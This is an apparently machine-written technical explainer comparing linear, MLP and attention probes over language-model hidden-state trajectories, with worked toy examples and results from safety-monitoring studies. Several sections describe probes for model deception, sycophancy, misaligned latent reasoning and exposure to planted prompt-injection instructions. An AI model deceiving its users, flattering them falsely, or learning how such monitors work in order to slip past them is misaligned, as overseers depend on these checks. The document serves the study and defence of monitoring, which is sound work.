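# Linear, MLP and attention-based probes over the step-by-step hidden states of language models

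## What a hidden-state trajectory is and how a probe reads it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal states as input and predicts one thing from them, usually a yes-or-no label. For a language model, it might predict whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, or whether the solution the model is writing will end in the right answer. The model computes these states anyway, so a probe adds only its own computation, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that informed this deployment.

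The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. The probes did not affect the networks, and those fitted to deeper layers separated the image classes better.

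An image network of that kind processes a picture once, while a language model produces new hidden states at every step. A probe has to turn this whole sequence into one prediction, and probe designs differ mainly in how they do this and how complex they are.

### Hidden states, layers and steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of D numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, where D is 4,096. Each token in this model has 33 hidden states, one from the initial embedding and one from each of the 32 layers.

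Most probes read a single layer, often one from the middle of the network. A step is one unit of the model's work, and what counts as a unit depends on the model and the question. The hidden state at step s is h_s, and the trajectory is the sequence of states h_1 to h_S at that layer.

In a conventional, or autoregressive, model, the natural unit of a trajectory is the token. The model writes one token at a time, and a causal mask lets each position use only itself and the text before it. A state therefore stays the same when more text follows, so researchers can record all the states of a finished text in one pass, as Sun and colleagues do, instead of recording them during generation. A prompt also has a trajectory, since the model forms a state for each token it reads. Kramár and colleagues collect these states in a matrix with D rows and one column per token.

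When a model solves a problem in a chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps, the trajectory can use a coarser unit, the reasoning step. Sun and colleagues told their model to open each step with a marker ("Step 1:", "Step 2:"). They kept the hidden state of the token just before each step marker and just before the final-answer marker. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned model's median solution had four reasoning steps, which gives five vectors. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, average the states of the four tokens before each marker.

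Reasoning steps are less clearly defined than tokens because they depend on the layout of the text. When Sun and colleagues dropped the formatting instruction, the model still wrote "Step" markers in 64.5% of its answers, but they had to split the rest at paragraphs, lines, list numbers or sentence ends. Step numbers are also not comparable across solutions. As He and colleagues point out, "Step 2" may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They rescale every solution to the same number of phases, so that the first step always falls in the first phase and the last step in the last.

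Diffusion language models have a third kind of step, the denoising pass. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. It starts from the prompt followed by a fully masked response. At each pass, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once, and the sampling procedure masks most of these predictions again, typically those with the lowest probability. The next pass starts from the result. With 128 response positions and 32 evenly spaced passes, about four more tokens become final each time. The number of passes is a setting that trades quality against speed, so S is the same for every prompt run under that setting.

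LLaDA has no causal mask. Every position draws on the whole text, and every pass computes every state afresh, so a single pass leaves behind one vector per position and not just one new vector. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, who built safety probes for four models of the LLaDA family, therefore begin with a three-way array of D numbers by L positions by S passes. They average over the positions, on the ground that attention in both directions spreads safety-relevant information across the tokens. The result is a D-by-S matrix H with one column per pass:

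H = [h_1, h_2, …, h_S]

For their eight-billion-parameter models D is 4,096 and S is 32. The 128 response positions alone would give 16.8 million numbers per prompt at one layer, and the averaged matrix holds 131,072. The price is that a probe on H can no longer tell where in the text a sign of harm stood, only at which pass it appeared. (Liu and colleagues number the passes backwards, so that their h_1 is the final one.)

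Two papers use "trajectory" in related but different senses. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) records how each token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next, so its sequence runs over layers as well as tokens. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) uses "probe trajectory" for the series of scores that a probe gives as the text grows. That series has one probability per token, while a trajectory of hidden states has D numbers per step.

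### From a matrix to one number

Whatever the unit, the task has the same form. A probe is a function f that takes the matrix H and returns one real number, the logit z = f(H). The logistic function turns the logit into a probability:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The final verdict is "yes" if p exceeds a threshold, most obviously 0.5. A monitor that should rarely flag harmless users may need a higher threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set, separate from the training and test data, to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the largest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

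Training needs examples with known answers. Each trajectory carries one label y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Liu and colleagues label each prompt as unsafe or safe, and Sun and colleagues label each solution by whether its final answer is right. The label belongs to the trajectory as a whole, and nobody marks the steps at which the evidence appears. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

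If the true label is 1, a logit of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a logit of −2 gives a loss of 2.13, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An optimiser adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss over the training set. Liu and colleagues go through their data 50 times in batches of 256, while Kramár and colleagues make 1,000 updates, each on the entire training set. Both train only the probe and keep the language model frozen, so the probe can use only the information already in the hidden states.

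Before training, Liu and colleagues also normalise the states by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. They compute both on the training split alone, so that no information about the test split leaks into the probe. For probes that read the full trajectory, they use one mean and one standard deviation per entry of the vector, taken over all examples and passes. Sharing these statistics across passes preserves any drift over time that all trajectories have in common. Separate statistics for each pass would remove this drift by setting the average state at every pass to zero.

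The designer of a probe must also choose which layer to read, though this may matter little in this setting. When Liu and colleagues moved their finished monitor between layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, its score changed by about half a point in a single run. Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoid choosing one layer by placing a probe on each of several layers and training another small layer to combine the probes' logits.

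### How to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of cases a probe gets right. It is easy to understand but misleading when one label is rare. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a probe that labels every prompt safe has 95% accuracy.

Macro-F1, unlike accuracy, gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The probe that always answers "safe" has an F1 of 0.97 on safe prompts and 0 on harmful ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.49. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which only a small minority are toxic, a linear probe on the last pass of LLaDA-8B-Instruct reached 90.3% accuracy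 but only 76.0% macro-F1 in tests by Liu and colleagues.

Two formulas are called macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets all 100 members of one class right but only 100 of the 10,100 members of the other. The first formula gives 0.02, which seems fair for a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time, while the second gives 0.50. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula, and Liu and colleagues use it. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists papers that used the second as late as 2022, so the formula behind a macro-F1 from an unfamiliar source is worth checking.

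AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it needs no threshold. Suppose two harmful prompts receive logits of 3 and 0.5, and two harmless ones receive 1 and −2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged but can greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe may therefore keep a high AUROC on new data and still raise far too many false alarms. Sun and colleagues and Chrabąszcz and colleagues report AUROC, while Liu and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1, and these metrics cannot be converted into one another.

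### Transform, score, aggregate

Kramár and colleagues describe a scheme that covers most probe designs in use. The probe first transforms each hidden state h_s into a new vector or leaves it unchanged. It then computes a score z_s for each step. Finally, it aggregates the scores z_1 to z_S into the single logit z.

Four probe designs implement this scheme differently. A linear probe skips the transformation and uses a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries as its score. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe puts at least one nonlinear hidden layer before the score, so the effect of one entry can depend on the others. An attention probe uses the hidden states to compute each step's weight in the aggregate. A recurrent probe, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes the steps in order and passes a memory from one to the next. It fits the scheme less well because its transformation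 of a step depends on all the steps before it.

Pooling means reducing a sequence of states or scores to one. Mean pooling averages over the steps, max pooling keeps the largest value, and last-step pooling keeps only the final step. In a majority vote, the probe classifies each step separately, and the more frequent label becomes the final prediction.

How much it matters whether a probe reads one state or pools several depends on what a step is. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the prompt and the chain of thought, whether a model's final response would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 72.0% when the probe read only the last token, 91.3% with mean pooling and 92.5% with max pooling. The probability read from a single token changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, which explains much of the gap. A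 well-chosen single state can do better. Sun and colleagues used the state just before the answer marker to predict whether the answer would be right, and got an average AUROC of 81% across layers. The last step of a denoising trajectory is an average over every position in the text, so the weak result for single tokens doesn't imply that a probe reading only that step would do poorly.

A probe can pool the states and score the result, or score each state and pool the scores. The two orders give the same result when the score is linear and the pooling is a mean, but generally not when there is a nonlinear transformation in between. Kramár and colleagues run their MLP on each token's state and average the outputs, while Liu and colleagues average the states and run the MLP once. Both call the result an MLP probe with mean pooling, but the two probes compute different functions and require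 different amounts of compute. Their attention probes differ in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues transform each token's state first and take a weighted average of the scores, whereas Liu and colleagues take a weighted average of the states and pass it through an MLP.

### Five small trajectories

Real trajectories are too large to check by hand, but five invented ones, each with four steps (S = 4) and one number per hidden state (D = 1), are enough to show how the probe designs differ. The number can represent the strength of a signal, such as harmful intent, at that step. The trajectories are named by letter, and trajectory D is unrelated to the dimension D.

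| Trajectory | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | h_4 | Mean | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no sign at any step |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | weak and steady |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | one burst at the third step |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | one burst at the second step |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | steady, twice as strong as B |

B, C and D have the same mean, although B is flat and C and D are each concentrated entirely in a single step. C and D contain the same four numbers in a different order.

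## The case for a linear readout

The case for linear probes rests on the claim that language models represent many properties, such as harmful intent or the correctness of an answer, each along a single direction in the space of hidden states. The further a state lies in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. If this is right, a weighted sum of the state's entries recovers the property, and a more complex probe would add little.

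*Ulterior Motives* (2026) used logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, to look for misaligned reasoning in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. The paper's reason for this choice is that if such a probe also works on data outside its training set, misalignment lies along "a consistent direction" that a monitor can track with almost no computation.

The design of language models gives some reason to expect such directions. A model scores each possible next token by taking a weighted sum of the entries of its final hidden state. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that applying the same weights to states from earlier layers already gives something close to a next-token prediction. The paper tries to explain the success of linear readouts in a deep nonlinear network by the constraints of the architecture.

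Linear probes also have practical advantages that don't depend on the theory. A linear probe on a state with 4,096 entries has 4,097 parameters, one weight per entry plus a constant. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used 5,000 examples to fit and cross-validate probes on every layer of a model in about 30 seconds on one GPU. A few hundred labels can be enough. With 200 or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results by first compressing the states to three directions related to the label, but the full linear probe did better with 500 or more.

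A linear probe is also easy to inspect, because researchers can run it over any text and see which tokens raise its score. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with a probe that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's. Across 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe had learned a quirk of its training data, in which the ChatGPT samples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

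### The formula and its variants

A linear probe gives the state at step s the score

z_s = w · h_s + b = w_1 h_s,1 + w_2 h_s,2 + … + w_D h_s,D + b

where w is a vector of D weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes". Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation. A simpler method needs no optimiser: it sets w to the average state of the positive examples minus the average state of the negative ones.

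With this score, three of the pooling methods introduced earlier become:

- **Last step:** z = w · h_S + b.
- **Mean:** z = w · h̄ + b, where h̄ is the average of h_1 to h_S.
- **Majority vote:** "yes" if z_s is positive at more than half of the steps.

With a mean, as noted earlier, the order of scoring and pooling doesn't matter, and one line of algebra shows why:

(1/S) Σ (w · h_s + b) = w · ((1/S) Σ h_s) + b = w · h̄ + b

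The first step holds because a weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums, and because averaging S copies of b gives b. It requires only that every step use the same w and b. Kramár and colleagues write their linear probe as an average of token scores, and Liu and colleagues write theirs as the score of an average state, but the two formulas are equivalent. Training therefore needs only one vector per example. A monitor can keep a running total of scores without storing any states, and it can show how much each step contributed.

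The equality does not hold for a majority vote, which reduces each score to a yes or a no before combining them. With w = 1 and b = −0.5, trajectory C from the earlier table (0, 0, 4, 0) has scores of −0.5, −0.5, 3.5 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.5, so the mean-pooled probe outputs "yes", while the vote is three to one for "no". Liu and colleagues fit one probe to averaged states and use it for both readouts, which can therefore disagree even though they share the same weights.

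The order of scoring and combining tokens also matters when a probe takes a maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) scores each token and keeps the highest score, whereas *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the highest value of each entry across the tokens and scores the resulting vector. With two states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both weights equal to 1, the first method gives 1 and the second gives 2. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each entry works poorly, and they doubt that single entries of a hidden state are meaningful on their own.

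### What the mean-pooled probe cannot separate

On the five small trajectories, the mean-pooled probe gives these logits:

| Trajectory | Mean | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | b |
| B, C and D | 1 | w + b |
| E | 2 | 2w + b |

B (weak and steady) and C (one burst) have the same average, so they get the same logit for every choice of w and b, and training cannot separate them.

The probe also cannot pick out B from both A and E, because B's mean lies between theirs and a single threshold cannot put B on one side and both A and E on the other. Picking out B would require w + b to be positive while b and 2w + b are both negative. But b and 2w + b add up to 2(w + b), so if both are negative, w + b is negative too.

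The other variants solve only part of this problem. With w = 1 and b = −0.5, the vote and the last-step probe both classify B as positive and C as negative. Neither can separate B from both A and E, for the same arithmetical reason, and the last-step probe cannot distinguish C from A because both end in 0.

Real hidden states can have thousands of entries, so a model may represent "moderate" along a different direction from "strong", and a weighted sum could then find B. Two real trajectories will also rarely have exactly the same mean. Experiments are needed to show how much these limits matter in practice.

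### Correct answers and deception

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the correctness of an answer can be predicted from the hidden states at such points. They split each chain of thought at these words, had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the answer in each chunk with the true one, and kept the last-layer hidden state of the chunk's final token. They did this for six open models on four datasets, three of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles, which made 24 cases.

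Zhang and colleagues' probe is nominally an MLP, but they searched over 0, 16 and 32 hidden units, and with 0 the probe is linear. The selected probe was linear in 15 cases, had 16 units in eight and had 32 units in one. The selection rule favoured linear probes because it took the smallest of the ten probes with the best validation accuracy, so a linear probe only had to rank in the top ten of 216 configurations. In nine cases none did, although a third of the configurations were linear, which suggests that hidden units helped there. Zhang and colleagues list only the selected configurations, so it is unclear how much the hidden units helped.

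For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the search chose linear probes on both MATH, a set of competition problems, and the logic puzzles, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.67. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop the model once the estimated probability that an answer was correct passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy at a length where the probe's rule gave 87.4%.

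The signal grows stronger as the model nears its answer. The probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 74% just before the end, with a peak of 79%. *ChainSearch* (2026) tracked linear probes along reasoning traces on a synthetic task, and their AUROC for predicting whether the final answer was correct reached about 0.94 by the end. Late hidden states are therefore a good choice for questions of this kind.

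Linear probes are also the usual choice for detecting lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined eight earlier lie and deception probes, all linear, which differed mainly in their training data. One comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe the Apollo method and repeat it on a smaller model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The method uses two system prompts, one telling the assistant to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. Both are followed by the same true statement, cut off five words before its end. The probe reads the hidden states only over this statement, where the words are identical and only the hidden states can differ. It scores every token and averages the scores.

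On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio's version on Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.000 on held-out pairs similar to its training data and 0.706 on the role-play scenarios. They consider model size the most plausible explanation, but they did not test a larger model.

Their other results show that the best pooling depends on where the evidence is. For recognising conversations with high real-world stakes, the mean-pooled logistic regression reached 0.774 on new data and the last-token probes about 0.69. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, last-token probes did best and mean-pooled ones did worst. The replies in that dataset followed a template and differed mostly in the final word, so averaging diluted the signal. The research group EleutherAI likewise found that mean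 pooling did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared the two on model responses and found that they did about equally well on familiar data, but the mean did better on unfamiliar data.

### Is it really one direction?

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for those above seven billion, and over 90% for the reasoning versions of the larger models. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, though a linear probe needs only one good direction to work.

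Lee and colleagues reach a simpler picture for hallucinations. They used three models of seven to eight billion parameters and three datasets that pair factual with hallucinated answers. When they removed the direction from the average factual state to the average hallucinated one, AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499, which they take as proof that this direction is necessary. However, the same fall would happen for any property. Removing this direction gives both classes the same mean, and the logistic loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero, so logistic regression has nothing to learn. (At zero weights, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the difference between the class means, and the loss is convex, so a zero gradient marks its minimum.)

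Two of their other results are better evidence. The direction between the means gave an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.952 for a regularised logistic regression on all entries. The regression is also a single weighted sum, but it discounts entries that vary for unrelated reasons. An MLP with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so allowing a nonlinear readout made almost no difference. These results are for answers supplied by the datasets. In a small trial on text the model had generated itself, the same direction between the means scored 0.477, no better than guessing.

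### Comparisons with richer methods

The broadest comparison is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 yes-or-no datasets on subjects from spam to grammar. Using the last-token states of Gemma 2 9B and at most 1,024 training examples per dataset, they compared logistic regression with four alternatives: logistic regression on compressed states, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and MLPs with one to three hidden layers. Logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method. It also did better on average than probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a hidden state as a large set of mostly inactive features.

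Each method was tuned over ten configurations. For logistic regression, these covered the whole range of its only hyperparameter, regularisation strength. For the MLPs, ten random draws covered about 4% of the 225 possible combinations. Some of the linear probe's lead may therefore come from being easier to tune, though that is an advantage for anyone with limited time.

More recent results also mostly favor linear probes. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes detected whether a model had read text containing planted instructions, with an average AUROC of 0.964 over four layers. An MLP with residual connections averaged 0.897. All the probes were trained with the same learning rate for ten passes through the data, which may have suited the linear ones better.

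*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) suggests that the better choice of probe depends on the amount of data. With 565 examples, a two-layer MLP had a lower macro-F1 than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, the MLP scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause.

### Badly trained baselines

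When the gaps are this small, the way the linear probe is trained can determine which design scores higher. On instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression with a common default regularisation setting had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.950 for an MLP. With much stronger regularisation, the linear probe rose to 0.957. A researcher who kept the default would have concluded that the signal was partly nonlinear.

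The optimiser can have a similar effect. EleutherAI trained mean-pooled linear probes on two small Gemma models with AdamW, the standard optimiser for neural networks, and with LBFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. On most datasets, the LBFGS probes were at least as accurate as the AdamW probes. A regularised logistic loss has a single minimum, so two optimisers that reach it produce the same probe. Either AdamW stopped short of the minimum or its form of regularisation led to a different one. EleutherAI published the results as scatter plots without an average gap, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

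The choice of optimiser can change how probes compare. EleutherAI's attention probes with eight heads (eight separate sets of step weights) always beat the mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW, but they beat those trained with LBFGS on only most datasets. A lead of one or two points over a linear probe is therefore weak evidence for a richer design unless the optimiser and regularisation were chosen specifically for the linear probe.

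## The case for a multilayer perceptron

A linear probe's decision boundary is always flat. Better training can close a small gap between a linear probe and a richer one, but it can't change that shape, and a flat boundary can't separate some properties' "yes" cases from their "no" cases. The simplest example is the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the two conditions are the axes of a square, the "yes" cases sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the "no" cases, though an MLP probe can.

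*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and tested whether its hidden states encode the state of the board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and a two-layer MLP made far fewer errors. On a network with random weights, the MLP was wrong about 26% of the time and barely improved on the linear probe, so the MLP's success on the trained network depended on what that network had learned.

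*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found a linear code in Othello-GPT's states by labelling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reached 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% at the last. Colour is the exclusive or of ownership and turn, since a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's.

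*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve a linear classifier that is given where discs were placed but not which ones were later flipped. Adding the hidden states raised its accuracy by 0.180 on the mine/yours labels but did not raise it on the colour labels. So a linear probe was enough once the labels matched the model's encoding. But the designer of a safety monitor usually starts from a fixed question and doesn't know in advance which labels would make the answer linear.

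### The formula and its size

A two-layer MLP probe computes

z = w_2 · Dropout(ReLU(W_1 h + b_1)) + b_2

where h is a hidden state or an average of several. The matrix W_1 has K rows and D columns, so W_1 h + b_1 contains K different weighted sums of the state's entries, one for each hidden unit. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights w_2 combine the results into one logit. Without ReLU, the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum and the probe would be linear.

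Each hidden unit has a flat boundary of its own. It contributes nothing on one side of this boundary and a steadily growing amount on the other. Together, the K contributions produce a decision boundary made of flat pieces that meet at angles. (Polynomial probes, which multiply entries together, are another way to get a curved boundary.)

Dropout operates only during training. At each update it sets a random share of the hidden units to zero, which discourages the probe from relying on any one of them. Liu and colleagues tried shares from 0 to 30% and used validation data to choose among them.

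Two hidden units solve a problem that defeated the mean-pooled linear probe, which could not pick out trajectory B (mean 1) from both A (mean 0) and E (mean 2). The function

ReLU(m) − 2 · ReLU(m − 1)

of the mean m gives 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for E. Subtracting 0.5 makes the logit positive for B and negative for the other two.

With D = 4,096 and K = 256, the size that Liu and colleagues use, the MLP has about 1.05 million parameters, nearly all of them in W_1. A linear probe has about 4,000. The MLP is still only 0.013% of the size of an eight-billion-parameter model. On diffusion models, Liu and colleagues found that the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.2 to 11.7 points of macro-F1.

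When an MLP outperforms a linear probe, the cause could be its nonlinearity or its larger number of parameters. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) adds nonlinearity without adding parameters. It builds on an earlier probe that reads grammar from the language model BERT. The earlier probe learns a linear map meant to place two words close together if few links separate them in the sentence's grammatical tree. White and colleagues kept the map but passed the distances through a radial basis function, a bell-shaped curve that makes large distances level off.

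The share of links that the probe recovered rose in all six languages White and colleagues tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found this function more effective than the linear probe. However, two other nonlinear functions brought no consistent gain in White and colleagues' tests. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances rose in three languages and fell in three. The gain seems to have depended on the particular function, not on nonlinearity alone.

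### Pooling before or after the nonlinearity

The function that separates B from A and E also outputs 1 for C and D, because they have the same mean as B. A larger network would not help, since any network that receives only the mean must give the same output for trajectories with the same mean.

Applying the nonlinearity to each step before averaging avoids this loss. With the single hidden unit ReLU(h − 1), every step of B gives 0, while the steps of C give 0, 0, 3 and 0. The average for C is therefore 0.75. The table also shows the two-unit function applied to the mean and, separately, to each step.

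| Trajectory | Two units, applied to the mean | ReLU(h − 1), applied to each step, then averaged | Two units, applied to each step, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, B scores higher than all the others. C and D remain tied in every column because an average ignores order.

Liu and colleagues average before applying the MLP, while Kramár and colleagues apply the MLP to each token. Kramár and colleagues' description of the input as a "pooled or single token activation vector" can mislead, because their formula averages the MLP's outputs. Averaging first takes less computation because the MLP runs only once per trajectory. If applied at every step, it would run 32 times for each of Liu and colleagues' denoising trajectories and more than 900,000 times for a typical prompt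 in Kramár and colleagues' long-context tests. Even then, the MLP uses very little computation per token compared with the language model.

For their majority vote, Liu and colleagues train the MLP on averaged states and then apply it to single steps. Unlike a linear probe's scores, an MLP's scores for single steps need not average to its score for the averaged state. Single steps may also lie in regions where the MLP had no training examples.

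A theorem in *Deep Sets* (2017) describes what a probe that ignores order can compute in principle. Any function of a set can be written as

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

which means transforming each element with φ, adding up the results and transforming the sum with ρ. The proof covers elements from a countable collection. For sets of real-valued vectors of a fixed size, *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives a similar result: this form can approximate any continuous function that ignores order.

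The theorem allows a nonlinearity both before and after the sum, but each of the two MLP probes has only one of them. Kramár and colleagues' version has φ but no ρ, apart from the final logistic function, so it can't separate trajectories with exactly one burst from those with none or two. Each burst changes the score by the same amount, which puts the score for one burst halfway between the scores for none and two. A second small network after the pooling would remove this limit, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find the right weights.

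### Finding the important steps of a solution

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well linear and MLP probes predict whether a model can still reach the right answer when a single reasoning step, roughly a sentence, is removed. It tests five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP (4,780 problems) and MATH-500 (500).

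To label the steps, they first used gradients to trace which sentences influenced the answer, directly or through later sentences, and labeled the rest "removable". They then tried deleting the influential sentences one at a time, starting with the least influential. A sentence stayed deleted if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained probable under the model. They labeled the sentences that remained "important". Sentences deleted in this second round received no label, so the probes' data contained only the clearer cases. The two classes were equally large, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

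Nikankin and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence. They then either averaged over the layers too or gave the probe the states of all layers side by side. The table shows the mean accuracy over the five models. Each MLP had 128 hidden units.

| Probe | Layers | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | averaged | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| MLP | averaged | 80.0% | 81.7% |
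| Linear | all, side by side | 78.4% | 81.4% |
| MLP | all, side by side | 81.4% | 82.2% |

On HARP, adding a hidden layer to the probe helped more than letting it read all of the language model's layers instead of their average. The hidden layer added 4.2 points when the probe read the average and 3.1 when it read all the layers. Reading all the layers added 2.6 points to the linear probe and 1.4 to the MLP.

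On MATH-500, adding the hidden layer alone raised accuracy by 3.9 points, using the extra layers alone raised it by 3.6, and doing both raised it by 4.4, so either change alone brought most of the benefit. With all layers available, the MLP led the linear probe by only 0.8 points. This is less than the standard deviation of the linear probe's accuracy across random splits, which was 0.9 to 3.7 points depending on the model. Averaging over layers discards information, so part of the MLP's larger lead on averaged layers may arise because they are a poor input for the linear probe.

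A fairly simple decision boundary seems to be enough. On HARP, using all layers, an MLP with 16 hidden units reached 80.6%, and one with 4,096 reached 81.3%.

Two choices in the experiment may favor the MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for all probes, and the linear probe may have needed different values. They also report each probe's best accuracy over 30 passes through the data, measured on the evaluation split itself. This raises every score, especially where accuracy fluctuates from one pass to the next.

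The content of the hidden states mattered more than the probe's design. When the model processed each sentence without the problem or the preceding reasoning, the averaged-layer MLP's accuracy on HARP fell from 80.0% to 65.3%, and its lead over the linear probe shrank to 0.9 points.

### Overfitting and random seeds

A probe with a million parameters can memorise a few thousand training examples, including their accidental features. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, extra depth hurt performance on the smaller dataset, MATH-500. With averaged layers, five-layer MLPs scored a mean of 79.0% there, against 81.7% for two-layer ones, and did worse than the linear probe for two of the five models. On HARP, the difference between the two depths was only 0.3 points. Nikankin and colleagues also tried small transformers on the states of every token and layer, but these did worse than the simpler probes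 and took much more compute to train.

Overfitting may also explain the MLP's slightly lower scores on the 565 examples in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, where it trained for a fixed 20 passes without early stopping. However, its macro-F1 was at most 0.024 lower, while scores on different parts of the data had a standard deviation of up to 0.09, so the results don't establish that the MLP was worse.

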